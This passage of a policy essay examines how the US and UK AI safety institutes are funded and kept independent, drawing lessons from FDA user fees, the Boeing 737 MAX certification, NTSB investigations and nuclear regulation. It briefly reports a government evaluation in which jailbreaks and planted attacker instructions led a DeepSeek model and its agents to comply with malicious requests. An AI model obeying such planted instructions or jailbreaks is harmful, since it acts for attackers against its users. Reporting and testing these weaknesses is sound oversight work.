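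People who want strict regulation also ask for the same funding. Some two dozen advocacy groups, universities and AI companies signed a letter, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), in favour of a larger NIST budget. A call for funding is therefore not, by itself, evidence that someone is trying to avoid binding rules.

OpenAI's support could make the institute dependent on AI companies in a new way, whatever OpenAI's motives are. An institute with a yearly budget needs support in Congress every year, and AI companies are among the best-connected allies it could have. If their lobbying helped raise its budget from $10 million to $28 million, its leaders would have a reason to stay on good terms with them, even though the companies had paid none of it. This pressure is probably weaker than the fear of losing access to models, and it would be weaker still if Congress set the budget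 for five years at a time. A good test of OpenAI's sincerity would be whether it still asked Congress to fund the institute after a harsh report on one of its own models.

### What drug companies' fees bought

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the best-studied example of a regulator that takes money from the industry it regulates. By the early 1990s it had too few reviewers, and a new medicine often waited more than two years for a decision. Drug companies were willing to pay for more staff if the money made reviews faster. Congress wrote this bargain into the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992.

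A company pays one fee when it applies for approval of a drug and another each year for drugs already on the market. In fiscal 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million. The company owes the fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. In return, the agency promises to meet deadlines. Under the first agreement, it aimed to decide 90% of standard applications within twelve months and 90% of urgent ones within six. Later agreements cut the standard target to ten months. The agency can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, so the law does not directly reward approval.

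Congress also tried to stop the fees from replacing public money. The FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps its own spending on drug review above a minimum. Even so, the fees have grown much faster than that spending and now cover about two-thirds of the cost of the FDA's human drug programme.

The law expires every five years, next in September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry's trade associations over the fees, the deadlines and many details of how it will review drugs. It then sends the result to Congress, which has little time to change it because the agency would have to lay off reviewers if the fees lapsed. In 2022 Congress renewed the law on the last possible day. Since 2007 the FDA has also had to consult patient and consumer groups regularly and publish minutes of its talks with industry, but those groups do not pay fees and have much less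 leverage.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. Faster approvals benefited patients who needed those drugs as well as the companies.

It is harder to establish whether the drugs became less safe. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that after 1992 the FDA approved an unusual number of drugs in the last weeks before a deadline. It then compared drugs approved in the final two months with drugs approved at other times.

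The odds that a drug would later be withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the last-minute group as for the other drugs. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, for example, about 10% of the last-minute drugs would be. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. The odds of a later "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label, were 4.4 times as high for the last-minute group.

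FDA officials replied in the same journal that the study had misclassified some drugs, and that the agency's own records showed no statistically significant link. Carpenter and his colleagues revised their data and stood by the pattern. In a 2012 study, Carpenter and different co-authors again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. They also examined the FDA's advisory committees, and suggested that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review, when experts can still raise doubts.

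Broader comparisons give mixed results. The Government Accountability Office found that 3.1% of new drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000, a difference that chance could easily produce. Frank and colleagues (2014) followed drugs for up to 16 years and found 26.7 withdrawals or new black-box warnings per 100 drugs approved after the law, against 21.2 per 100 approved before it. Doctors and regulators also became better at noticing side effects, which could explain part of this increase.

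The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn led to the loss of at most 56,000. On those figures, the law did more good than harm, even if it made some decisions worse.

None of this shows that FDA reviewers favour the companies that pay. Carpenter's evidence concerns deadlines, which Congress could have imposed without fees. But the companies used their payments to win those deadlines, and the deal also affected what work the agency could fund. For the first ten years, the FDA could not spend fee money on monitoring approved drugs for side effects. Companies were paying for faster reviews, and this monitoring would not have sped them up.

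The same could happen in AI testing. Developers who helped set the terms of a fee would probably want quick results before launch, and would be less eager to pay for long studies of released models or research into whether a model can hide its intentions. A fixed testing period would also encourage testers to finish by the deadline even if they still had doubts. The 30-day limit in the June order could already have this effect.

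AI companies would also be in a stronger position than drug companies when negotiating fees. A drug company needs the FDA to keep working because it can't sell a new medicine until the agency approves it. An AI company can launch a model even if an institute hasn't started testing it, so it would lose very little if the talks failed, while the institute would lose its income.

### Fees, levies and taxes

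How a government collects the money matters as much as who provides it. The House draft from Obernolte and Trahan would let the US institute charge fees, so Congress may soon have to decide how to collect them.

A fee for each test would be the worst choice while testing is voluntary, because a company could withdraw both its model and its money with one decision. In the earlier example, the institute gains 3 by publishing a harsh report and has an even chance of losing four rounds of testing, each worth 1. Its expected loss is 2, so it publishes. If each round also brings in a fee worth 0.5, the expected loss rises to 0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3, equal to the gain, and publishing no longer leaves the institute better off.

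This problem arose in American accounting. Until 2002, the accounting profession funded the Public Oversight Board, which supervised the firms that audit listed companies. In 2000 the board planned special reviews of whether the big firms were independent of their clients, and the profession's association refused to pay for them. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced this arrangement with a new regulator whose budget is approved by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Listed companies must fund the regulator, mostly in proportion to their market value, even if they dislike its inspection reports.

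Companies can't threaten to stop paying a compulsory levy like this one, but they can still fight over the amount. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges the largest online platforms for the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the charge, and in 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had set out its method for calculating the charge in the wrong kind of legal act. The charge is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide profit, so a platform that makes a loss pays nothing. A similar cap for AI would exempt some of the developers that most need testing, because building frontier models can cost more than it brings in. A levy based on revenue or computing spending would avoid this.

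Even when a charge is compulsory, the companies paying it can gain influence over their regulator if they are few and can switch to another one. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by charges on the savings banks it supervised. Washington Mutual alone provided 12 to 15% of its revenue, according to a Senate investigation, and a bank could move to another regulator by changing its type of licence. The office was notably lenient towards Washington Mutual, which collapsed in 2008. An AI levy would have even fewer large payers, but they could not avoid it by switching to another institute if the levy covered everyone who sells advanced models in the country, wherever the developer is based.

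| | Negotiated fee | Levy set by the legislature | General taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the amount | The institute and companies, before the legislature votes | The legislature, by a formula | Ministers and the legislature |
| How companies can press the institute | By refusing terms, or demanding speed | By lobbying or suing over the formula | By lobbying against its budget |
| How politicians can press it | By refusing to renew the deal | By changing the law or capping what it may spend | By cutting the next budget |
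| Work most at risk | Slow research and tests after release | Whatever the law leaves out | Findings that embarrass the government |

General taxation is simple and protects an institute best from companies. Testing costs little for a national government, so a levy on AI companies is not needed to pay for it. The argument for a levy is that it could give an institute steady income through several elections and would make the companies creating the risk bear the cost.

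A sensible levy would have its rate set in law for at least five years and would go to the treasury, which would pass on a fixed amount to the institute. The institute's income would then not depend on how many models it tested for a particular company or on whether that company had a bad year. Ministers and legislators would still have to agree not to renegotiate the amount after an unwelcome report.

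Even steady money won't protect an institute from a director who doesn't want to spend it. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than through a yearly vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 its new acting director, Russell Vought, who was also President Trump's budget chief, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next payment.

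## How the US and UK institutes fared under changing governments

No law stops a president or prime minister from reshaping these institutes, and each has now worked under more than one national leader. By November 2026, the US institute had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its test results. The UK institute had grown, and its directors had just sent the Prime Minister a warning that he made public.

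### Washington renames its institute

President Biden signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in London two days later. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo set it up without waiting for Congress. Early in 2024 she chose Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, as its director. Kelly had influence with the administration, but her appointment also tied the institute to one president.

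Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had created it under its own authority. Kelly left within weeks. In February, the US delegation to an AI summit in Paris included no one from the institute, and Vice President Vance said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March, Wired reported that NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with the institute's outside research partners and was asking them to work on reducing "ideological bias".

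Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes the change as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation.

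The institute's testing changed less than its name. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, and both companies described serious technical work with it that September. For about a year after Trump's return, anyone judging the institute by its tests rather than its press releases could reasonably have thought it had come through the change of government fairly well.

### Were the reports on Chinese models political?

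In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House asked the US institute to check Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda and censorship. On 30 September the institute published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The institute also counted four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models' answers. Lutnick presented the report as proof that American AI was far ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

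Eric Hartford, who builds open models, argued that NIST had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. The critics have a point about the choice of subject, which came from the White House, and about Lutnick's use of the results. Extra safeguards around the closed American models may also explain part of the gap. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone who distrusts the institute's figures can repeat many of the tests. I know of no evidence that officials altered a result.

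Selective publication is a bigger problem than false numbers. The American models appeared in the report mainly as a standard of comparison. If an institute publishes detailed weaknesses in Chinese models but handles most of those in American models privately, the public will get a flattering view of the American industry even if every published figure is correct.

### The halt to public reports

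Trump's June 2026 order involved his administration in testing AI models much more than its earlier rhetoric had suggested. Cameron (2026) called the change drastic in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a model's launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

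About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported the instruction to stop publishing. Hsiao (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Journal had several sources and that the news intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

The reason reported in the press was that officials wanted a pause while they implemented the order. If so, the pause should have ended in August, when the White House finalised the testing framework that the order called for. But in November the Associated Press found that the institute was still not publishing its research. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the institute, according to the story on ABC News, so the public still depends on anonymous accounts for both the instruction and the reason for it.

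The halt was partial. The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 dates from July, and NIST still publishes guidance on how to test models. But the institute's own regular reports on its findings have mostly disappeared.

It seems unlikely that the White House imposed the halt mainly to hide embarrassing findings. Reports on DeepSeek also stopped, even though they suited the administration's message about American superiority. A blanket security rule that nobody got round to lifting would explain the halt at least as well. Whatever the reason, when an institute publishes nothing about a new American model, readers can't tell whether it found the model harmless, found it alarming or never tested it.

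The Associated Press compared the institute with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and shares the data with the public. Unlike crash results, some findings about a model could help an attacker, but that does not explain why the government can't publish even a rating.

### A resignation and an unpublished framework

The White House removed Collin Burns as director within days of his appointment. Chris Fall took over in April and resigned in July, about six weeks after the reports of the halt. The timing is weak evidence that the halt led to his resignation.

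Since July, the head of NIST has also been the institute's acting director, while having to defend the rest of NIST against a proposed budget cut of more than half. So nobody has had the sole job of arguing for the institute inside government, including for its right to publish.

In August the administration finalised its voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it had not released the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then the non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for its release. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported accusations that officials could use the framework to hide manipulation and corruption. Nobody outside government can check these allegations without the documents.

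The two sides in the lawsuit reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents. It refused in a letter from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked American companies to hold new models back from British testers.

It may be right to keep some of the framework secret, such as test questions that a developer could use to train its model. The public has a much stronger claim to know who chooses the tests, who sees the results and whether a White House official can change a conclusion than to know those details. Developers need to know at least some of the terms to take part, so the secrecy leaves the public less informed than the companies being tested.

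### Congress asks, and the White House moves closer

Members of Congress had been writing to the administration about testing and secrecy since the summer. In the autumn the Democrat Maria Cantwell and the Republican Mike Rounds urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber defence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. They addressed their letter to Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who chairs Trump's AI task force, and Michael Kratsios of the White House science office, not to the institute's acting director or Lutnick.

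Letters like these can embarrass an administration, but they can't force it to publish. Congress could require publication through a condition on the institute's funding or a separate law. By mid-November it had not finished the 2027 budget.

In October the press reported the plan to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, though Reuters could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department to confirm it. In November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, in which officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The two accounts may describe the same change at different stages.

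An informal reporting line is harder to oversee than a formal transfer. Congress and the courts could read an executive order from Trump moving the institute, but there may be no record if a White House official phones a tester about a draft. The tester also has to guess whether the official's comment is a suggestion or an instruction.

The administration has also looked elsewhere for help with AI risks. In its statement to the Associated Press, the White House pointed to the new task force and to a risk report Trump had commissioned from his council of science advisers. In September he had asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. His administration has not explained who will check that they comply, though its own testing institute would be an obvious choice.

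### Testing Anthropic while fighting it

The institute's results are especially hard to trust in Anthropic's case, because the government was acting against the company while its institute was testing the company's models. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and in June the institute's own parent department restricted foreigners' access to two of the company's models. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled in August that one of the Pentagon's supply-chain designations was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another made under a different law.

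The White House was also extending its influence over releases in general. CNBC reported in July that officials were deciding which organizations could use the newest models (republished by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen who got access themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House did not approve private companies' releases. That is correct under the June order, but a company in a dispute with the government might not feel free to refuse a request.

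If the institute now published a harsh report on an Anthropic model, critics of the administration would suspect that the report was meant to punish the company. A mild report would raise the suspicion that the institute was protecting a government supplier, because some agencies, reportedly including the National Security Agency, use Anthropic's models.

A calculation shows how much interference could matter. Suppose a reader thinks a new model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Without interference, the institute writes a harsh report on nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten safe ones. The table shows how likely the reader should think it is that the model is dangerous after seeing the institute's report, using invented probabilities of interference.

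| Political interference | After a harsh report | After a mild report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 10% |
| 30% chance that officials order a harsh report | 72% | 10% |
| 15% chance that they order a harsh one, 15% that they order a mild one | 78% | 22% |

If readers knew that the government would only push for harsh reports, a mild report would keep its full value, because its mild findings could only have come from the testers. When officials might push either way, both kinds of report lose value. The third row is closer to Anthropic's position in 2026, and the loss of value occurs even if nobody has interfered.

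A second evaluator would help because readers could compare its report with the US institute's. METR has published summaries of its own tests of Anthropic's models, and the UK institute could also serve as a second evaluator when the White House does not object.

### Three prime ministers in London

The UK institute has survived one change of governing party and one change of prime minister within a party. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative, lost power in July 2024 to Labour's Keir Starmer, and Andy Burnham, also of Labour, has since succeeded Starmer.

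Starmer's government at first planned to give the UK institute more independence. Labour had promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run day to day. Parliament has still not received a bill to do this.

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced the institute's new name and a narrower remit that left out bias and freedom of speech. He also set up a team with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to work on criminal misuse. The timing made it look as though he was following Washington, and he may have been.

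The damage was limited. The UK institute kept studying loss of control and how AI persuades people and affects their emotional lives. Losing its work on bias still mattered, because the British regulators that deal with discrimination don't have the institute's early access to frontier models.

Burnham made the next big change within days of taking office in July 2026, when he abolished the institute's parent department. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that an urgent question in the Lords about the change put the government under pressure to clarify its funding and strategy for AI and science. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, the journalist James Ball (2026) found experts divided and wrote that it was unclear how much of the work the AI minister would oversee from day to day. A consultant who works closely with the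 government told Ball that he didn't expect to get anything done before September or October.

The reorganisation was still incomplete on 11 September, when Koopman (2026) reported in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* that some of the old department's staff did not know where they would work. It is unclear whether any of them were from the institute. The institute lost early access to Anthropic's newest model that same month, so it needed help from the centre of government while officials were still settling in. On 30 November, the footer of the institute's web page with de Zoete and Burnikell's letter still listed the institute under the abolished department.

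The new structure may have helped the institute's independence by separating testing from promoting investment in AI, which its old department combined. Koopman reports that AI growth, investment and infrastructure have gone to the business department. But the separation is partial, because the institute still sits beside the officials who promote AI in the civil service and beside the AI Taskforce, which Lord Vallance chairs.

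### Close ties to Downing Street

The institute had links with the Prime Minister's office long before Burnham moved it. Oliver Ilott, its first director, had run the part of that office that handles domestic policy. His successor, Adam Beaumont, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, who now leads it with Nate Burnikell, advised Sunak on AI while Sunak was setting the institute up.

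De Zoete's return under a Labour prime minister is a good sign that the parties agree. By contrast, it would be surprising if Trump appointed Biden's AI adviser to run the US institute. But people who have worked in Downing Street also know what a prime minister finds awkward, and may avoid it without being told to.

Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. When the Cabinet Office announced her move, Kanishka Narayan thanked her for building up the institute and for establishing AI Growth Zones, areas meant to attract data centres. She therefore helped lead the technical testing of AI companies' models while advising on how to bring AI investment to Britain.

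She gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. She is now the institute's vice-chair and the AI Taskforce's security adviser. These roles probably involve less conflict, because she advises the taskforce on security. She also has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. There is no public evidence that her advisory work affected a test result.

People close to Downing Street can also have ties to AI companies. Matt Clifford, another former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of the research agency ARIA. In her September letter, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether recusal could be enough to manage it. Clifford knows the small group of people who decide the institute's future, though he does not run the institute himself.

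### The letter of 29 November

De Zoete and Burnikell's letter reached Burnham on a Sunday, and he quoted from it to a parliamentary committee the next day. No 10 published all four pages that afternoon.

According to Byrne, Burnham read out passages in which the directors wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The directors called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. This was the background to their warning that AI could outrun human control.

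Burnham added that the prospect of AI improving itself unaided seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". In Byrne's transcript those words are Burnham's own comment on the passage, but a Reuters story in The Straits Times attributed them to the institute. The difference is small, and the directors may well agree with him, but the scientists' carefully hedged judgement had become firmer within hours, after a politician presented it. Because No 10 had published the full letter, anyone could compare the two versions, which they can't do with the US institute's findings.

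The letter also fitted a plan already under way. Burnham had spoken to Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis on Saturday, the day before the letter arrived. He brought the committee four principles for an international agreement, on human control, transparency, independent checks and the benefits of AI. The Prime Minister's Office released a statement about the principles about ten minutes before it released the letter.

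The warning is no less sincere for that, but the institute's best-known judgement is now part of one prime minister's campaign. In October Taylor described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder, and its position has since become more delicate. A future prime minister who opposed such an agreement might see the institute as Burnham's project, much as Trump's officials saw the US institute as Biden's. Burnham reduced that risk a little by telling the committee that Sunak deserved the credit for creating the institute.

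### How the two records compare

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Kelly until early 2025; in 2026 Burns for days and Fall for about three months; NIST's head acting since July | Ilott, then Beaumont, then de Zoete and Burnikell together |
| Staff | No published headcount; the Associated Press reports departures | Over 100 technical staff, up from a little over 30 around its first anniversary |
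| Budget | Up to $10 million in 2026, voted yearly | £60 million a year planned to 2030, with £120 million more announced |
| Remit | Moved towards standards, adoption and competition with China | Lost bias and freedom of speech, kept loss of control |
| Publication | Results mostly halted since June 2026 | Still publishing, including on named models |

The UK institute has clearly done better, although it has changed leaders twice in three years and moved within government once. Each outgoing leader handed over a working institute, whereas the US institute lost its director and its public reports within a few weeks of each other and had regained neither by November.

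### Design or political agreement?

Both governments created their institutes without legislation, and both institutes relied on companies' consent. British ministers were roughly as free to change their institute as American officials were, and they did change it. The lack of a statute therefore can't explain why only one institute fell silent.

Some of the difference comes from design. British directors are civil servants, and a new prime minister does not normally replace them. In the United States, the head of a new body like this one routinely leaves when the presidency changes hands, as Kelly did. The British budget plan also covers several years. The UK institute's size probably helps too, because people would notice if work by a hundred scientists with reputations and outside collaborators suddenly stopped appearing.

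Political agreement seems to have mattered more. Sunak, Starmer and Burnham all wanted Britain to have a respected testing institute. The US institute also had support in both parties. A House committee voted unanimously to put it into law, and a Republican senator asked the White House to let it publish. That support did not restore its reports, because the people who controlled publication worked for the president. An institute without legal protection needs the goodwill of the person who can silence it, and support from others does little to make up for its absence.

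The British record is therefore weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because no prime minister is known to have wanted the institute to be quiet, and the institute complied the one time a minister wanted it to drop a subject.

A statute would help only if it covered the right things. If H.R. 9363, the House committee's bill, had been law when Trump returned to office, his officials could not have abolished the institute, but they didn't try to. The bill sets no fixed term for the director and no duty to publish, so they could still have removed Burns and halted the reports, and the testing framework could still have stayed secret.

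An extra clause requiring publication of at least a summary of each evaluation might have changed the events of June 2026. An instruction to stop would then have broken the law unless a written exception allowed it.

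## What aviation, nuclear, oil and weapons oversight show

The US government has spent decades trying to protect technical agencies from the companies and politicians they rely on. Useful comparisons include the five that approve airliners, investigate crashes, license reactors, police offshore drilling and test weapons. Official inquiries usually follow disasters, so the best-documented cases tend to be failures. The crash investigators and weapons testers help correct for this, because both have often published findings that powerful people disliked.

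### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an American airliner's design before the manufacturer can sell it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so for over 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Regulators in other countries do the same. In 2005 the FAA created a programme under which Boeing could choose and manage these employees. About 1,500 Boeing staff did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the plane's approval, it had delegated 79 of 91 tasks.

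The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a pilot's command. The software relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor was faulty, it could push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing had good reason to worry about MCAS long before the crashes. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, while federal guidance assumes a response within four. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". At least four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In 2013 Boeing staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because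 calling it new might lead to closer scrutiny and more pilot training. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing supported the plan. Boeing also had a contract with Southwest Airlines that would cost it at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots.

The FAA knew that MCAS existed, but some of its officials had outdated information about it. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a more powerful version. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash, in Indonesia in October 2018. That December the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, bringing the death toll from the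 two crashes to 346.

The House report, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, called the FAA's failure "regulatory capture". It described senior FAA managers overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, for instance on lightning protection for the 787. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure. Senate Republican staff reached similar conclusions. They found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reaction times even after the crashes, when the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021).

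The FAA could have refused to approve the plane, which gave it far more power over Boeing than any AI safety institute has over a developer. That power was of little use while Boeing controlled so much of what the agency knew. The representatives sometimes broke no rule by staying silent. An institute that relies on a developer's own test results has the same weakness and cannot block a launch.

Delegation also had a good record before 2018. From 2010 to 2018, while manufacturers were approving most of the certification work on their own aircraft, US airlines flew more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death over the whole period. Delegating the approval of familiar, low-risk designs may be reasonable, but the FAA was supposed to keep the approval of new and safety-critical features like MCAS for itself.

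The *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each company representative individually and makes it illegal for a supervisor to interfere with the representatives' work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about a design or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. FAA advisers can talk to the representatives directly, which Boeing's internal procedures had made difficult. FAA staff can't receive bonuses for meeting certification deadlines, and people the FAA hires from a manufacturer can't supervise oversight of that manufacturer for a year. Congress was also correcting its own instruction from two years earlier, when, as the Congressional Research Service notes, it had told the FAA to speed up approvals by making full use of delegation.

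The reform of design approval appears to have lasted, though most of the evidence comes from the FAA itself. The FAA (2026) approved another version of the plane, the MAX-7, in August after almost a decade of review. It said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other safety-critical areas.

Boeing has meanwhile regained a different power, to certify that each finished plane is fit to fly. The FAA took this power away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. After a panel flew off a MAX in mid-air in January 2024, the agency also limited production. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some certificates again, alternating weeks with government inspectors (FAA, 2025), and in July 2026 it restored the full power (FAA, 2026). Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that Boeing and the government inspectors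 had been reaching similar findings.

Comparing a company's checks with the government's is a sensible way to decide how far to trust the company, and resembles the repeat measurements that exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. But Boeing knew about the comparison, and a company's good behaviour during a trial it knows about is weaker evidence of what it will do afterwards.

### Company engineers in crash investigations

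The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also relies on Boeing's engineers, but it gives them much less control over the result. Congress created the board within the Transportation Department in 1967 and made it fully separate in 1974, so that investigators could criticise the department and the FAA without answering to either.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has about 400 employees and investigates roughly 2,500 accidents and incidents a year, according to the agency's *The Party System*. That is about six per employee. To cope, the board invites manufacturers, airlines and other organisations with useful expertise to become "parties" to an investigation, though they may not send lawyers. A Boeing engineer, for example, might help examine a damaged part or interpret flight data, but would report to the NTSB while doing so.

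The head of each investigative group then writes a factual report, and the parties check it for accuracy before it goes into a public file. The board's own staff then analyse the evidence and write the final report without the companies. A company can propose a cause and recommendations, but these also go into the public file, so readers can see what it wanted the board to conclude. The board's members debate the report at a public meeting, where the parties may not interact with them. The president nominates the five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one political party, according to the NTSB (2018).

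The board also controls what companies say during an investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a party needed the lead investigator's approval before releasing information that the board had not yet published. In AI testing, by contrast, the evaluator usually needs the company's permission to disclose confidential evidence.

This system has repeatedly produced findings that the parties disliked. After a battery fire on a parked 787 in Boston in 2013, the board blamed Boeing's design and the FAA's failure to notice the problem, although both had taken part in the investigation. In 2018 it removed Tesla from an inquiry into a fatal crash because the company had released information about the crash, though Tesla said it had already withdrawn. The board finished the inquiry without Tesla and in 2020 named the limitations of Tesla's Autopilot software among the causes.

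Boeing challenged the board more seriously after the 2024 panel accident, when it shared unpublished details with reporters and speculated about the cause. The board cut off Boeing's access to the information that investigators were gathering and subpoenaed it to appear at a hearing. In June 2025 the board blamed the accident on Boeing's poor training and oversight of factory staff, and also criticised the FAA. An AI developer could respond to such criticism by refusing to let a safety institute test its next model. Boeing could not withhold its next plane in the same way, because it needs the FAA's approval to sell one and the board can demand evidence by law.

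The NTSB's method still has weaknesses. Company engineers can influence an investigation by choosing which facts to mention. A RAND study that the board commissioned in the late 1990s warned about conflicts of interest and recommended more use of outside experts. The board also cannot force anyone to act on its recommendations. In 1972 it recommended changes to the DC-10's cargo door after one blew open in flight. The FAA settled for an informal agreement with the manufacturer, and in 1974 the same kind of failure brought down a DC-10 near Paris, killing everyone on board.

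The NTSB's protection from politicians may be weakening too. The law allows the president to remove a board member only for causes such as neglect of duty. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the vice-chair, Alvin Brown, who challenged the dismissal in court. The argument for protecting NTSB members is stronger than the one for protecting Federal Trade Commission members in *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the NTSB mostly investigates rather than enforces, but it might still fail.

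An AI safety institute could copy much of this method without new powers. Developers' engineers could help run tests and correct factual errors, but only the institute's staff would write the conclusions. Developers would have to accept these terms voluntarily, and the institute would need enough staff to do the analysis itself.

### Splitting nuclear promotion from nuclear safety

Until 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety, a conflict much like that of the US institute, which tests AI models while helping American AI spread. In the mid-1960s the commission decided not to publish an updated study of how much damage a severe reactor accident could do, and outsiders obtained the material only in 1973. Hearings around the same time revealed that some of the commission's own scientists doubted that emergency cooling systems would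 work.

Congress abolished the commission in 1974. The job of promoting nuclear power eventually went to the Energy Department, and a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety. The NRC has five members with staggered five-year terms, and no more than three can belong to the same party. The law lets the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The nuclear industry pays most of the NRC's budget through compulsory fees, an arrangement similar to the drug regulator's.

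Many of the NRC's staff had moved over from the old agency. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC despite its new mandate. In 2001, the agency's staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but they agreed to let it run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's finances had strongly influenced the delay.

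Even so, the split held for half a century, and radiation from an accident at an American nuclear power plant is not known to have killed any member of the public in that time. The industry complains that the NRC became too cautious, which made reactors slow and expensive to build. A regulator has some reason to be too cautious if it gets blamed for accidents but not for plants that nobody builds. In 2024 both parties in Congress backed a law requiring the NRC to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power.

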